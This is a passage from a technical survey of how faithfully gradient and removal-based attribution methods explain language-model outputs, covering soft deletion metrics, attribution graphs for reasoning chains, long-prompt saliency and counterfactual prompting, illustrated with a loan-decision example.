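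The choice between deleting and replacing words sometimes changes which method looks better. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, while gradient scores stayed at about 83%. Switching between deletion and replacement moved five of the 28 combinations that used attention across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave higher win rates than deletion, probably because a review with four fifths of its words missing is barely readable.

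Special tokens caused the largest drop. In a small test on GPT-2, replacing words with an "unknown" token cut attention's win rate from 59.8% to 12.9% and gradients' win rate from 52.8% to 22.0%.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results from at least two kinds of removal and treating the difference between the results as uncertainty. This is sensible, but agreement between them doesn't prove that the gradient scores are faithful, since both kinds of removal produce text that no one would write.

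### Soft deletion

The top fifth is an arbitrary cutoff, and a test that uses a cutoff ignores the size of the scores. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed soft versions of the two measures, which use every score as a probability. Each token's score, s_i, must therefore lie between 0 and 1. Soft-NS, the soft version of sufficiency, keeps the token's embedding with probability s_i and otherwise replaces it with zeros. Soft-NC, the soft version of comprehensiveness, removes the token with probability s_i.

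Let D be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after this change, and D₀ the distance when zeros replace the whole prompt. (The measure is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.) Then

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Soft-NC = D / D₀

Higher results are better on both the Soft-NS and Soft-NC tests. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identified a flaw in this design. A method that gives words high scores on average keeps more words in the Soft-NS test and removes more in the Soft-NC test, and that alone can make it do well on both.

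For example, suppose a model reads a ten-word loan file and its output depends only on the word "missed", so that D is 0 if "missed" survives and D₀ if it does not. The average Soft-NS is then the score for "missed". One method gives "missed" 0.64 and the other nine words 0.04 each. Another gives all ten words 0.8, so its scores don't show which word mattered. The second method still gets a higher Soft-NS, 0.80 to 0.64, because it keeps eight words on average and the first keeps only one.

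The remedy is to make every method keep the same expected share of words, π. Huang and Chan raise each of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average over all m words is right:

(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π

They then compute the two measures with the adjusted scores and call the results π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. At π = 0.1, the informative method needs no adjustment, since its scores already average 0.1. The uniform method needs a power of about 10.3, which lowers all its scores to 0.1.

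| | Informative method | Uniform method |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "missed" | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Score for each other word | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Expected number of words kept | 1 | 8 |
| Soft-NS | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| π-Soft-NS at π = 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| π-Soft-NS at π = 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The bias is just as visible with real models. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and achieved a Soft-NS of 0.132. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and the plain gradient kept about 20 words and scored between 0.086 and 0.089. Under the original measure, random scores would have ranked as a better explanation than all three gradient methods.

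Even with π fixed, two methods that rank the words identically can get different results, because the power adjusts the average of the scores but cannot give two sets of scores the same distribution. The π-Soft measures therefore also favor scores that work well as probabilities, which most gradient methods are not designed to produce.

### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan also propose an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which applies the idea of gradient times input inside the attention layers instead of at the embeddings. At the last position of the prompt, an attention layer outputs a list of numbers o_c. Each is a weighted sum of the contents v_ic of the tokens i, with attention weights λ_i. Grad-ELLM takes the slope of the next token's logit ℓ with respect to each o_c and multiplies it by what each token contributed:

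H_i = max(0, Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂o_c) · λ_i · v_ic)

It then adds up these scores over several layers. The maximum discards tokens that lowered the logit, so the method can't show that a steady job counted against a refusal. For λ_i, the method takes the similarity scores from which the model computes its attention weights, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and uses them in place of the weights. The actual weights tend to concentrate on a few tokens, so this spreads the scores over more words, but it describes a slightly different computation from the one the model performed.

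Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds per film review on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients with 16 steps and 45 seconds for a method that zeroes out one token at a time.

Huang and Chan compared nine sets of scores, including random ones, on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used three classification datasets and two that call for longer answers, and averaged each measure over values of π from 0.05 to 0.95. No method was clearly best on sufficiency. On one model, DeepLIFT (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation), gradient times input and integrated gradients all scored about 0.505, within 0.001 of each other, while random scores got 0.427. On the other, gradient times input and the plain gradient tied for first at 0.467, with random scores at 0.365. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words, so they were not much use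 for finding a few decisive words.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness for both models, but the evidence is weak. On one model it led by 0.919 to 0.887, but that lead came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, where its Soft-NC score was 2.4. (Soft-NC can exceed 1 when a partly blanked prompt changes the output more than a fully blanked one.) Without BoolQ, three other methods have higher averages. On the other model it led by 0.520 to 0.517, and random scores got 0.499. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also chose how many layers to add up by using the same measures on which they then compared the methods, while the other methods mostly ran with default settings.

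### The objection that the altered text is unfamiliar

All these tests share a weakness, the validity problem from the definition by Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs. A prompt with parts missing is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change only because the input is strange. This problem affects the tests of an explanation as much as the explanation itself.

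Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often altering a sentence makes it unusually improbable to a language model. They calculated how improbable 200 ordinary sentences from film reviews were under Gemma-2b, and set a threshold that only the most improbable 1% exceeded. Then they altered, in several ways, the words that different attribution methods ranked highest, and counted how many sentences crossed the threshold. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, between 20% and 81% crossed it when those words were deleted, depending on the attribution method. When the words were replaced with mask tokens or "unknown" tokens, more than 93% did.

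Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh fine-tuned a version of Gemma on the classification task. For this model, almost no altered text crossed the threshold, whatever the alteration. They take this to mean that fine-tuned models tolerate damaged text. Their discussion also makes a more worrying explanation plausible. Fine-tuning erodes a model's general knowledge of language, so the model may have lost its ability to detect odd text.

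### Replacing words with fluent text

One reply to the objection is to replace the highest-scoring words instead of removing them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. In their test, they mask the 10% of tokens that an attribution method scores highest. The editor then fills the gaps to try to change the answer of the model being explained. If the answer stays the same, they repeat the test with 20% of the tokens, and so on up to 50%. A faithful method should pick out the words that matter, so the editor should need to replace fewer words to change the answer.

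Most of the edited sentences were normal inputs for the instruction-tuned model. Fewer than 3% crossed the threshold with the two smaller editors, and at most 11% with the largest. The attribution methods also ranked similarly whichever editor was used, but rankings from deletion, masking and the other crude replacements correlated poorly on the instruction-tuned model.

On the fine-tuned model, the simplest scores did best. For short film reviews, the editor had to change about 33% of the tokens when it followed the size of the plain gradient and about 45% when it followed random scores. Integrated gradients did no better than random, at 46%, perhaps partly because the test used only five steps along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues had needed 20 to 300 steps for an accurate result.

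The advantage shrank on the instruction-tuned model. On the short reviews, the best method, erasing one token at a time, needed about 41%, compared with 45% for random scores. On news articles with four possible topics, no method consistently beat random scores. These weaker results are the more relevant ones, since most people use instruction-tuned models.

The test rewards a method for finding words whose replacement can change the answer, but these need not be the words that produced the original answer. For example, if the editor can change the answer by replacing "truly" with "not", then "truly" is a good place to edit even if the model had ignored it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, who tested only classification, also warn that the editor may learn to exploit the first model's shortcuts.

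### Training a model to handle missing words

The other solution is to change the model so that inputs with missing words are no longer unlike its training data. Earlier researchers did this by deleting the supposedly important words from the training data and retraining the model. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it tests a new model instead of the one in use. The missing words can also reveal the correct label, because the choice of which words to delete may depend on it.

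Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid the repeated training by fine-tuning RoBERTa once, with words masked at random. They leave half of the examples in each batch intact to preserve ordinary performance. For each of the others, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and hide that share of the tokens. RoBERTa had already learned to fill in masked words in its original training, but with only about 15% of them hidden, while a deletion test hides up to 100%.

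They also check that the masked inputs are familiar to the model. Random masking during training does not guarantee this, because an explanation selects which words to mask instead of masking at random. They record the typical range of the model's activations on randomly masked validation texts, then calculate how unusual the activations are when the explanation chooses the words. This statistical test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that inputs are familiar.

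Madsen, Reddy and Chandar applied the procedure to 16 classification datasets and compared nine kinds of scores. Methods that mask words and record the effect were generally more faithful than gradient methods. This is partly expected, since the test works the same way, but on an ordinary model these methods would have relied on inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Some gradient methods also became more faithful after the new training.

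Guide Labs extended the idea from fine-tuning to all of training. It trained its model Steerling-8B on masked text throughout, which gives the model what the company calls a trained absence baseline. To score the words of a prompt, the company uses integrated gradients with the mask token's embedding as the reference input. During instruction tuning, the developers masked the user's prompt as well as the answer, so that prompts with masked words would still resemble the training data.

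Using the mask as the reference is better than using zeros, but the path still includes embeddings the model was never trained on, such as one 40% of the way from the mask to the word "missed". Integrated gradients average over these blends. Guide Labs describes the path as consisting of states the model was trained on, which seems true only of its two ends. The company's four interpretability metrics all concern the model's concept layer, so they do not test the word scores.

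A trained mask also means "unknown", not "none". For example, a model might learn rule AND from loan files with random gaps, where one in five applicants without income has missed payments. If a file shows no income and the payment record is masked, the best estimate of the probability of refusal is 0.2. Masking the payment record of an applicant with both problems therefore lowers the probability from 1 to 0.2, a score of 0.8, whereas a clean record would lower it to 0. Both results are correct, but the applicant probably wants to know the effect of a clean record.

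Steerling-8B scored lower on average than the models it was compared with, but they all had more training compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from its design. Before instruction tuning, it averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when it averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks and five models averaged 45.4. One of the comparison models, LLaDA, was also trained to fill in masked tokens, and it scored 61.8 before tuning and 54.7 after, so masked training alone does not explain the gap.

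Masking did cause one identifiable problem, a drop in the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The developers raised the typical share of hidden tokens from 20% to 80% over the main training run. The score began to fall once that share passed about 50%, and eventually fell by about a quarter from its peak. A further 150 billion tokens of training, with masking rates spread evenly and a better mix of data, raised the score by 17 points to 46.4.

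### What complete and linear methods cannot show

Better tests can identify which method works best on a given model, but one class of methods has a mathematical limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues study methods that are complete and linear. As before, a method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the reference. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

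The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model behaves near the actual input. For example, the user may want to know whether slightly increasing a feature would raise or lower the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all. No rule for answering such either-or questions from the scores can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing across all the models in the class.

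An example with one feature shows why. Let x be the size of the requested loan in thousands, let f be the log-odds of refusal, and compare a request of 5 with a reference of 0. In one model, f rises steadily as x/5. In another, it rises as x/2 until x = 4, where it reaches 2, and then falls by 1 for every further thousand. In both models f is 0 at the reference and 1 at the request, so any method that satisfies completeness gives the loan size a score of 1 in both. But asking for slightly less would lower the log-odds of refusal in the first model and raise them in the second. With more features, linearity lets us construct the same example for each one separately.

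Two assumptions make this possible. First, the feature must be able to vary around its actual value, and the reference must extend beyond that neighbourhood, so that the function can bend in between. Second, the class of models must include functions that bend this way. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent them, but linear models cannot. The proof covers continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues state that it extends to discrete features with more than a few values. Each fact in the AND and OR loan models has only two values, so the theorem does not cover them, though integrated gradients fail on them in much the same way.

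These results rule out some common readings of a heat map. A positive score does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero score does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who made the second inference in a study of clinical trials, treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on a treatment's measured benefit.

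The theorem concerns guarantees, so the scores could still be informative for the models that training actually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets of tables and images, where complete and linear methods also failed to reveal local behaviour reliably. They did not test language models, and "slightly more" of a word has no obvious meaning, so the result applies less directly to text than to quantities such as loan sizes.

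The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the plain gradient is not complete. The gradient is accurate for very small changes to the input but can be wrong for larger ones. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs. They say this simple approach can outperform many elaborate attribution methods.

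A separate limit applies when features tend to occur together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete (deciding between every pair) at once. Suppose nearly all applicants with missed payments also lack an income. Two training runs could then produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on missed payments and the other on income. If a ranking must place one feature above the other, it can be faithful to both models only by changing between them. A bank that retrains its model every month could therefore give the same applicant a different main reason each time, even if every decision stayed the same and every explanation was faithful.

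## Gradient scores for long prompts, generated text and reasoning

The scores described so far explain a single token, such as "refuse" after "Decision:". A model often writes much more, such as half a page of reasoning about the applicant's finances followed by a letter. Each token of that text comes from its own run of the model and has its own scores.

### One map for every generated token

Suppose a model reads a 1,000-token loan file and writes a 300-token letter. A gradient method then produces 300 maps, one for each token of the letter. Each map covers the file and the part of the letter the model had written by then.

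Most users want a single map. The common shortcut drops the scores for the model's own earlier words and adds up the rest. For scores that keep their sign, such as gradient times input, the total has a precise meaning, because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens:

log P(letter | file) = Σ_t log P(y_t | file, y_1 … y_(t−1))

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the combined map explains why the model wrote this exact letter, given the words already written at each step. Applicants rarely want that explanation, because it mixes the choice between "we regret" and "we are sorry" with the decision itself.

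The word that states the decision may even contribute very little to the gradient scores, because log-probabilities flatten out as the model becomes confident. After a sentence such as "This applicant is a high risk", the probability of "refuse" might be 0.999, and the gradients of its log-probability would then be about a thousandth of the gradients of its log-odds. Explaining the log-odds of that one word avoids the problem, but someone must first pick out the right word.

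Diffusion language models start from masked text and fill it in over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) extends integrated gradients to these models, giving separate scores for each layer and each step.

### A fact that acts through the reasoning

Take a prompt with one fact ("The applicant has missed payments") and one instruction ("Give the decision in one word"). The model writes a reasoning step, "This applicant is a high risk", and then the answer, "refuse". Suppose an attribution method gives these scores, scaled so that each row adds up to 1:

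| | Missed payments | Instruction | Reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step ("high risk") | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| Answer ("refuse") | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

The answer depends mostly on the reasoning step, which depends mostly on the missed payments. But a user who looks only at the answer's scores for the prompt will see 0.02 for the missed payments and 0.18 for the instruction, so the instruction will seem nine times as important.

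The low score is correct in a narrow sense, because once "high risk" is in the text, the payment record has little further effect on the decision. A backward pass from "refuse" treats the words of the reasoning step as fixed input. It can trace how the prompt affects the model's activations as it processes those words, but not how the prompt affected which words it generated. Deleting the payment record while leaving "high risk" in place has the same limitation. The applicant presumably wants to know what the model would have written, and then decided, if the record had been clean.

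Adding the two rows would bring the missed payments back, with a total of 0.92. But this gives equal weight to every sentence the model wrote, including any that had no effect on the answer.

### Attribution graphs

In December 2025, Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, proposed keeping the whole table and tracing influence through it. Their method, CAGE, can use any attribution method that scores an output against everything before it. It has three steps:

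1. Score each generated sentence against the prompt and all earlier generated sentences. (The method also works on single tokens, but sentences need less computation.)
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide each row by its total. Call the resulting table A.
3. Multiply the numbers along every path from a prompt sentence to the answer, then add up the paths.

Matrix multiplication does the third step for all sentences at once. A² contains the paths with one stop on the way, A³ those with two stops, and so on. With I as the identity matrix, the total influence is

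Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The series is finite because text can only influence what comes after it. In the loan example, the missed payments affect the answer both directly and through the reasoning step, so their score is 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.74. The instruction's score is 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the shortcut of summing direct scores, using four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and five attribution methods. In one test, the models solved arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences. A good explanation of the answer should spread its credit over all the original sentences. Coverage is the fraction of these sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. With four original sentences, an equal share is 25%, so a sentence counts as covered if it receives between 12.5% and 37.5%.

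CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40% and a maximum of 134%. Nearly all of the gain came from methods that alter the prompt. Average coverage over the four models rose from 0.23 to 0.43 when the scores came from replacing whole sentences. With integrated gradients, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.45 and fell slightly for two models. Even with CAGE, every attribution method left more than half of the original sentences outside the range on average.

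The measure also assumes that the model used every original sentence about equally, an assumption more about the problem than the model. A deletion test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the original output became improbable. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across three datasets, with modest average improvements of 11% to 16%. The altered prompts are still unlike ordinary text, so the validity problem remains.

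The normalisation in the second step discards information. The prompt's scores for a single generated sentence always add up to 1, so CAGE would divide 100% of the influence among the sentences of the file even if the model refused everybody. Normalisation also removes the difference that let plain gradients distinguish the loan models. At (1, 1), model AND has a slope of 1 for each fact, while a slightly softened version of model OR, f = x1 + x2 − 0.99·x1·x2, has a slope of 0.01 for each. After each row is divided by its total, each fact scores 0.5 in both models.

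Walker and Ewetz defend the design with examples in which unnormalised scores grew out of control and negative scores cancelled real influence. In a trial with Qwen3 8B, dropping the division by the row total made the sentence-replacement scores less faithful but made scores that combine attention with integrated gradients very slightly more faithful. The case for normalising is therefore weaker for gradient-based scores.

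### Removing steps of the reasoning

An investigator can fill in the same kind of table without gradients by removing one step at a time. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes AttriCoT, a method from IBM Research that does this for a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The method divides the prompt and the output into units, such as sentences. It then removes a unit, runs the model once over the remaining text, and records the probability of each later unit.

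For output unit t, they fit a linear model:

log P(unit t) ≈ γ_t + Σ_s w_st · I_s

Here I_s is 1 if the earlier unit s is present and 0 if not, and the weight w_st is its importance. Log-probabilities are averaged per token so that long units don't count for more. When each removal takes out only one unit, the weight is the drop in log-probability, unless the fit includes an optional penalty that shrinks the weights. A single run measures the effect of a removal on all later units, so a text with 100 units needs about 100 runs to fill in the whole table. Removing pairs of units as well takes more runs and improved the results only slightly.

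AttriCoT needs the model's probabilities for a text that the investigator supplies, but not the model's weights. It also keeps the rest of the reasoning as written. In the loan example, it would show that "high risk" depends on the missed payments and that "refuse" depends on "high risk", but it would not multiply the two scores. The investigator has to trace the chain from the missed payments to the refusal by eye or pass the table to a method like CAGE.

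Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on reasoning from four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using five datasets of mathematics, science and logic problems. They removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with those ranked most important, and measured the loss in log-probability. The closest competitor was the sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors*, which measures changes in the model's whole distribution over next tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored between 3% and 19% higher than the better version of sentence masking. On logic puzzles the two were nearly equal, and sentence masking was slightly ahead for one model. Asking a language model to rank the steps by importance gave much worse results than either method.

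The test favors AttriCoT because both measure how much removing units lowers the log-probability. The result is a good reason to prefer removal over asking a model to judge the units, but weaker evidence that AttriCoT's rankings are better than those of *Thought Anchors*.

Across the tables, the models also depended heavily on the prompt at the start of their reasoning, less as they went on, and then more again somewhere between the middle and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer they have already reached, but they have not yet confirmed this.

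Other evidence suggests that models often settle on an answer early. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning of three models after each sentence and made them answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. For Gemma 4 that sentence often came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and for gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. They also altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 95% of cases when the changes came after the jump, but in only 61% when they came before it and the model saw none of the later reasoning.

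This complicates any table of influence between steps. If the reasoning about a loan ends with "So the decision is to refuse," the model can copy its answer from that sentence, which will then get a high score even if the decision was settled ten sentences earlier. Later sentences can still affect the answer, however. When Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers after the jump, 28% of the answers changed.

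### One relevant sentence in a long prompt

Long prompts are a problem for gradient scores even when the answer is a single word. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, a 2025 conference paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence giving the password for an invented place, "the zone of Hagazin", in a long stretch of unrelated essays. The prompt ended by asking for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they scored every token of the prompt for its influence on the answer. Only the system instructions, the hidden sentence and the question should receive any of the score. The hit ratio is their share of the total.

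They tested seven existing methods:

- Gradient norm, which measures the size of the plain gradient.
- Gradient times input.
- Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers.
- TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling.
- TDD, which uses the model's probability distribution over next tokens.
- AtMan, which suppresses attention to a token and measures the effect.
- AT2, which fits a linear model to attention.

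They also tested ABO, a method of their own. These are the hit ratios for Mistral-7B (they reported attention rollout only for the older Llama-2-7B):

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% |
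| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% |

At 10,000 tokens, every existing method in the table assigned more than 94% of its credit to irrelevant text, and the two gradient methods assigned more than 98%. In an example scored with AT2, much of the credit assigned to irrelevant text went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

Most of the fall in the hit ratio comes from the extra text. The relevant part of the prompt stays the same length while the rest grows tenfold, so even a small average score per irrelevant token adds up to nearly all of the total. Relative to the share the relevant part would get if every token scored equally, the methods in the table did not get worse. AT2 gave it 2.8 times that share at 1,000 tokens and 7.8 times at 10,000. Gradient norm gave it 1.4 and 1.6 times, which is poor at both lengths.

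A ranking can therefore be useful even when the totals are bad. Zhang and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and asked Qwen3-14B questions about them. With gradient norm, accuracy was 80.5% after deleting a tenth of the tokens and 79.6% after deleting half. The equal-score baseline, which gives no information about which tokens to delete, got 45.5% after deleting half. Gradient norm was good at finding text the model didn't need, but much worse at finding the few words that mattered. When only 5% of the tokens remained, its accuracy was 10.1%, against 36.2% for AT2 and 51.2% for ABO.

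ABO adds an adjustable bonus to the attention that each token receives. It searches for the bonuses that make the answer most probable, with a penalty for adding too many, and uses the bonuses as scores. This identifies words that would support the answer if they received more attention, but these may not be the words that produced it. ABO also needs a new search for every answer, and at 10,000 tokens it still assigned about 85% of the credit to irrelevant text.

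### Worked examples in the prompt

Researchers disagree about how well gradient scores work on prompts that contain examples for the model to imitate, known as in-context examples. *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 workshop paper by Datta, Wang and colleagues, reports that integrated gradients reliably measured how much each example influenced the prediction. Later examples generally scored higher, as other researchers had found without using gradients.

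Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues got a much less favourable result in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024). They built puzzles in which all but one of the examples fit two rules. For instance, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. Then "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", which fits only adding two. An attribution method should give the example that rules out doubling one of the two highest scores. Across six tasks and six open models, integrated gradients had the lowest accuracy of the three gradient methods, and the simple gradient norm was often the best of them.

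The comparison was probably unfair to integrated gradients, because Ye and colleagues used a contrastive target (the right answer against the answer under the other rule) only for the other gradient methods. They offer a different explanation that is also plausible. Halfway along the path from zeros to the real prompt, the blended examples may no longer define the same task, so the gradients there may describe the wrong problem.

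Removing examples was the most accurate approach overall, but it also failed in many cases, for a reason similar to the one in model OR. One task had examples that fit both "pick the third letter" and "pick the odd one out". Without the decisive example, one small model defaulted to the first rule, answering 98% of questions correctly when that rule was right and 0.5% when it was wrong. When the default was right, removing the decisive example changed little, so the example got a low score. That score was faithful, because the model didn't depend on the example. Part of the apparent error therefore came from the researchers' assumption that the model must be using the decisive example.

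Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. On the one model tested with more examples, their accuracy held steady or improved as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100, even though a random guess became less likely to be right. Two differences may explain why this seems to conflict with the hidden-password test. Ye and colleagues checked which examples ranked highest, while the hit ratio adds up all the credit. The decisive example was also ranked against at most 99 others, rather than thousands of separate tokens.

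### Failures on real benchmarks

Puzzles and hidden passwords are convenient for testing because their answers are known, but they differ from most real use. In April 2026, Tan and colleagues applied AttnLRP with a contrastive target to mistakes that Qwen3 models made on four benchmarks. They used the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, for instruction following (IFEval), mathematics (MATH) and programming (EvalPlus), and a 4-billion-parameter model for GAIA2, a set of agent tasks whose prompts average about 12,000 tokens.

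A contrastive explanation needs a wrong token and a better alternative. Tan and colleagues looked for the earliest token at which the output went wrong. Four language models proposed candidates, and people checked them. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would correct the output. They also required the model's logit for the wrong token to exceed its logit for the replacement by more than 1.

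| Benchmark | Failures | Share with a clean pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% |

The most common obstacle was the lack of a suitable replacement, which ruled out about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2. For EvalPlus, a larger share was excluded because nobody could identify the first wrong token. Many failures don't come from a single mistake, or the model is too weak to recover from one. The results below therefore cover a minority of failures, probably those that suit this method best.

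In most of the clean cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the researchers could find a reason for the error by looking at the heat map. One prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas, and the model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls", where the alternative was "and". The word "commas" in the instruction clearly counted against writing a comma in the 4-billion-parameter model's scores, but not in the small model's. Ignoring relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

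To say that the model gave a word too little weight, people have to judge how much weight the word should have had. The two annotators agreed on the pattern in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before discussing their criteria, and in 83% of the EvalPlus cases afterwards. The categories are usable, but they partly reflect what the annotators found plausible.

Tan and colleagues could not explain many of the mathematics errors, even after tracing the scores through the model's layers. In one case, the model correctly wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, but gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. A heat map can show that this digit depends on "1.0175" and "20", but not how the model got the multiplication wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest that such errors need an analysis of individual neurons.

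To check the scores, they masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another in 60 cases until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with an older variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, and 3.7 with plain gradients. So the scores identified tokens that the mistake depended on. But they didn't mask random tokens as a control, and the model may have replaced one wrong token with another.

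Tan and colleagues also ran larger models on the same IFEval failures. Where a larger model succeeded, the scores for the instruction, the rest of the request and the earlier output all turned negative, meaning they favoured the better token. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. However, the scores divide up the logit difference between the two tokens, so their total will usually turn negative when that difference does. The shift in the instruction's scores is therefore informative only in comparison with the other parts of the prompt.

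Except on GAIA2, the researchers switched off the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering. When they switched it on for 21 IFEval cases as a check, 16 got the same labels. In four others, the model's reasoning led to a different pair of tokens, and in the last, the model never stopped writing.

Tan and colleagues scaled the colours of their heat maps by the highest score among ordinary tokens, leaving out tokens called attention sinks. The weights in each attention calculation must add up to 1, so even when nothing in the text is useful to a part of the model, the weight has to go somewhere. It often goes to a sink such as the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the request. Sinks can have such large scores that including them in the scale would make every real word look pale.

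Excluding these tokens is reasonable for display, but they can be part of the explanation. In one of the MATH errors, the beginning marker was a dominant influence on the wrong choice, and the reasoning in the text contributed very little. Tan and colleagues conclude that a built-in bias had overridden the reasoning. A heat map without the marker would have highlighted the strongest of the remaining words instead.

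## Changing one fact in the prompt and measuring the effect

A heat map is a prediction about how the model's output would change if part of the prompt were different. Anyone who can query the model can test that prediction by counterfactual prompting. In the loan file, an investigator might replace "has missed payments" with "has never missed a payment", leave the rest unchanged, run the model on both versions and compare the outputs.

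Changing one fact in the prompt avoids two weaknesses of gradient scores. The edited file is ordinary text, so the model does not have to process zeros or mask tokens. The model also writes new reasoning from the edited file, so the measured effect includes any influence the missed payments have through a sentence such as "This applicant is a high risk".

A single edit can still miss a fact that matters. Under model OR, the investigator has to change both facts together, and ten such facts have 1,024 combinations. *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient" to illustrate the same problem. Removing "doctor" or "patient" alone barely changes the story, because the model can infer one from the other. The paper's method looks for a group of words whose removal makes the original output least probable. It starts from the words with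 the largest gradients, swaps words in and out at random, and keeps the swaps that lower this probability.

### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the flip rate, which counts only changes that switch which of the two answers is more probable. It misses a fall in the probability of "refuse" from 0.95 to 0.85 but counts a much smaller fall from 0.51 to 0.49.

Divergence measures compare the probabilities themselves. Let P be the model's probabilities for the possible answers before the edit and Q the probabilities after it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

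KL(P‖Q) = Σ_k P(k) · log₂(P(k) / Q(k))

It is 0 when P and Q are identical and has no upper limit. It also depends on the order: the change from 0.95 to 0.85 gives 0.073, but the change from 0.85 to 0.95 gives 0.101. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) removes this asymmetry by comparing both with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2, it lies between 0 and 1.

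| Probability of "refuse" | Flip? | KL | JSD | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.073 | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.51 to 0.49 | Yes | 0.001 | 0.0003 | −0.08 |

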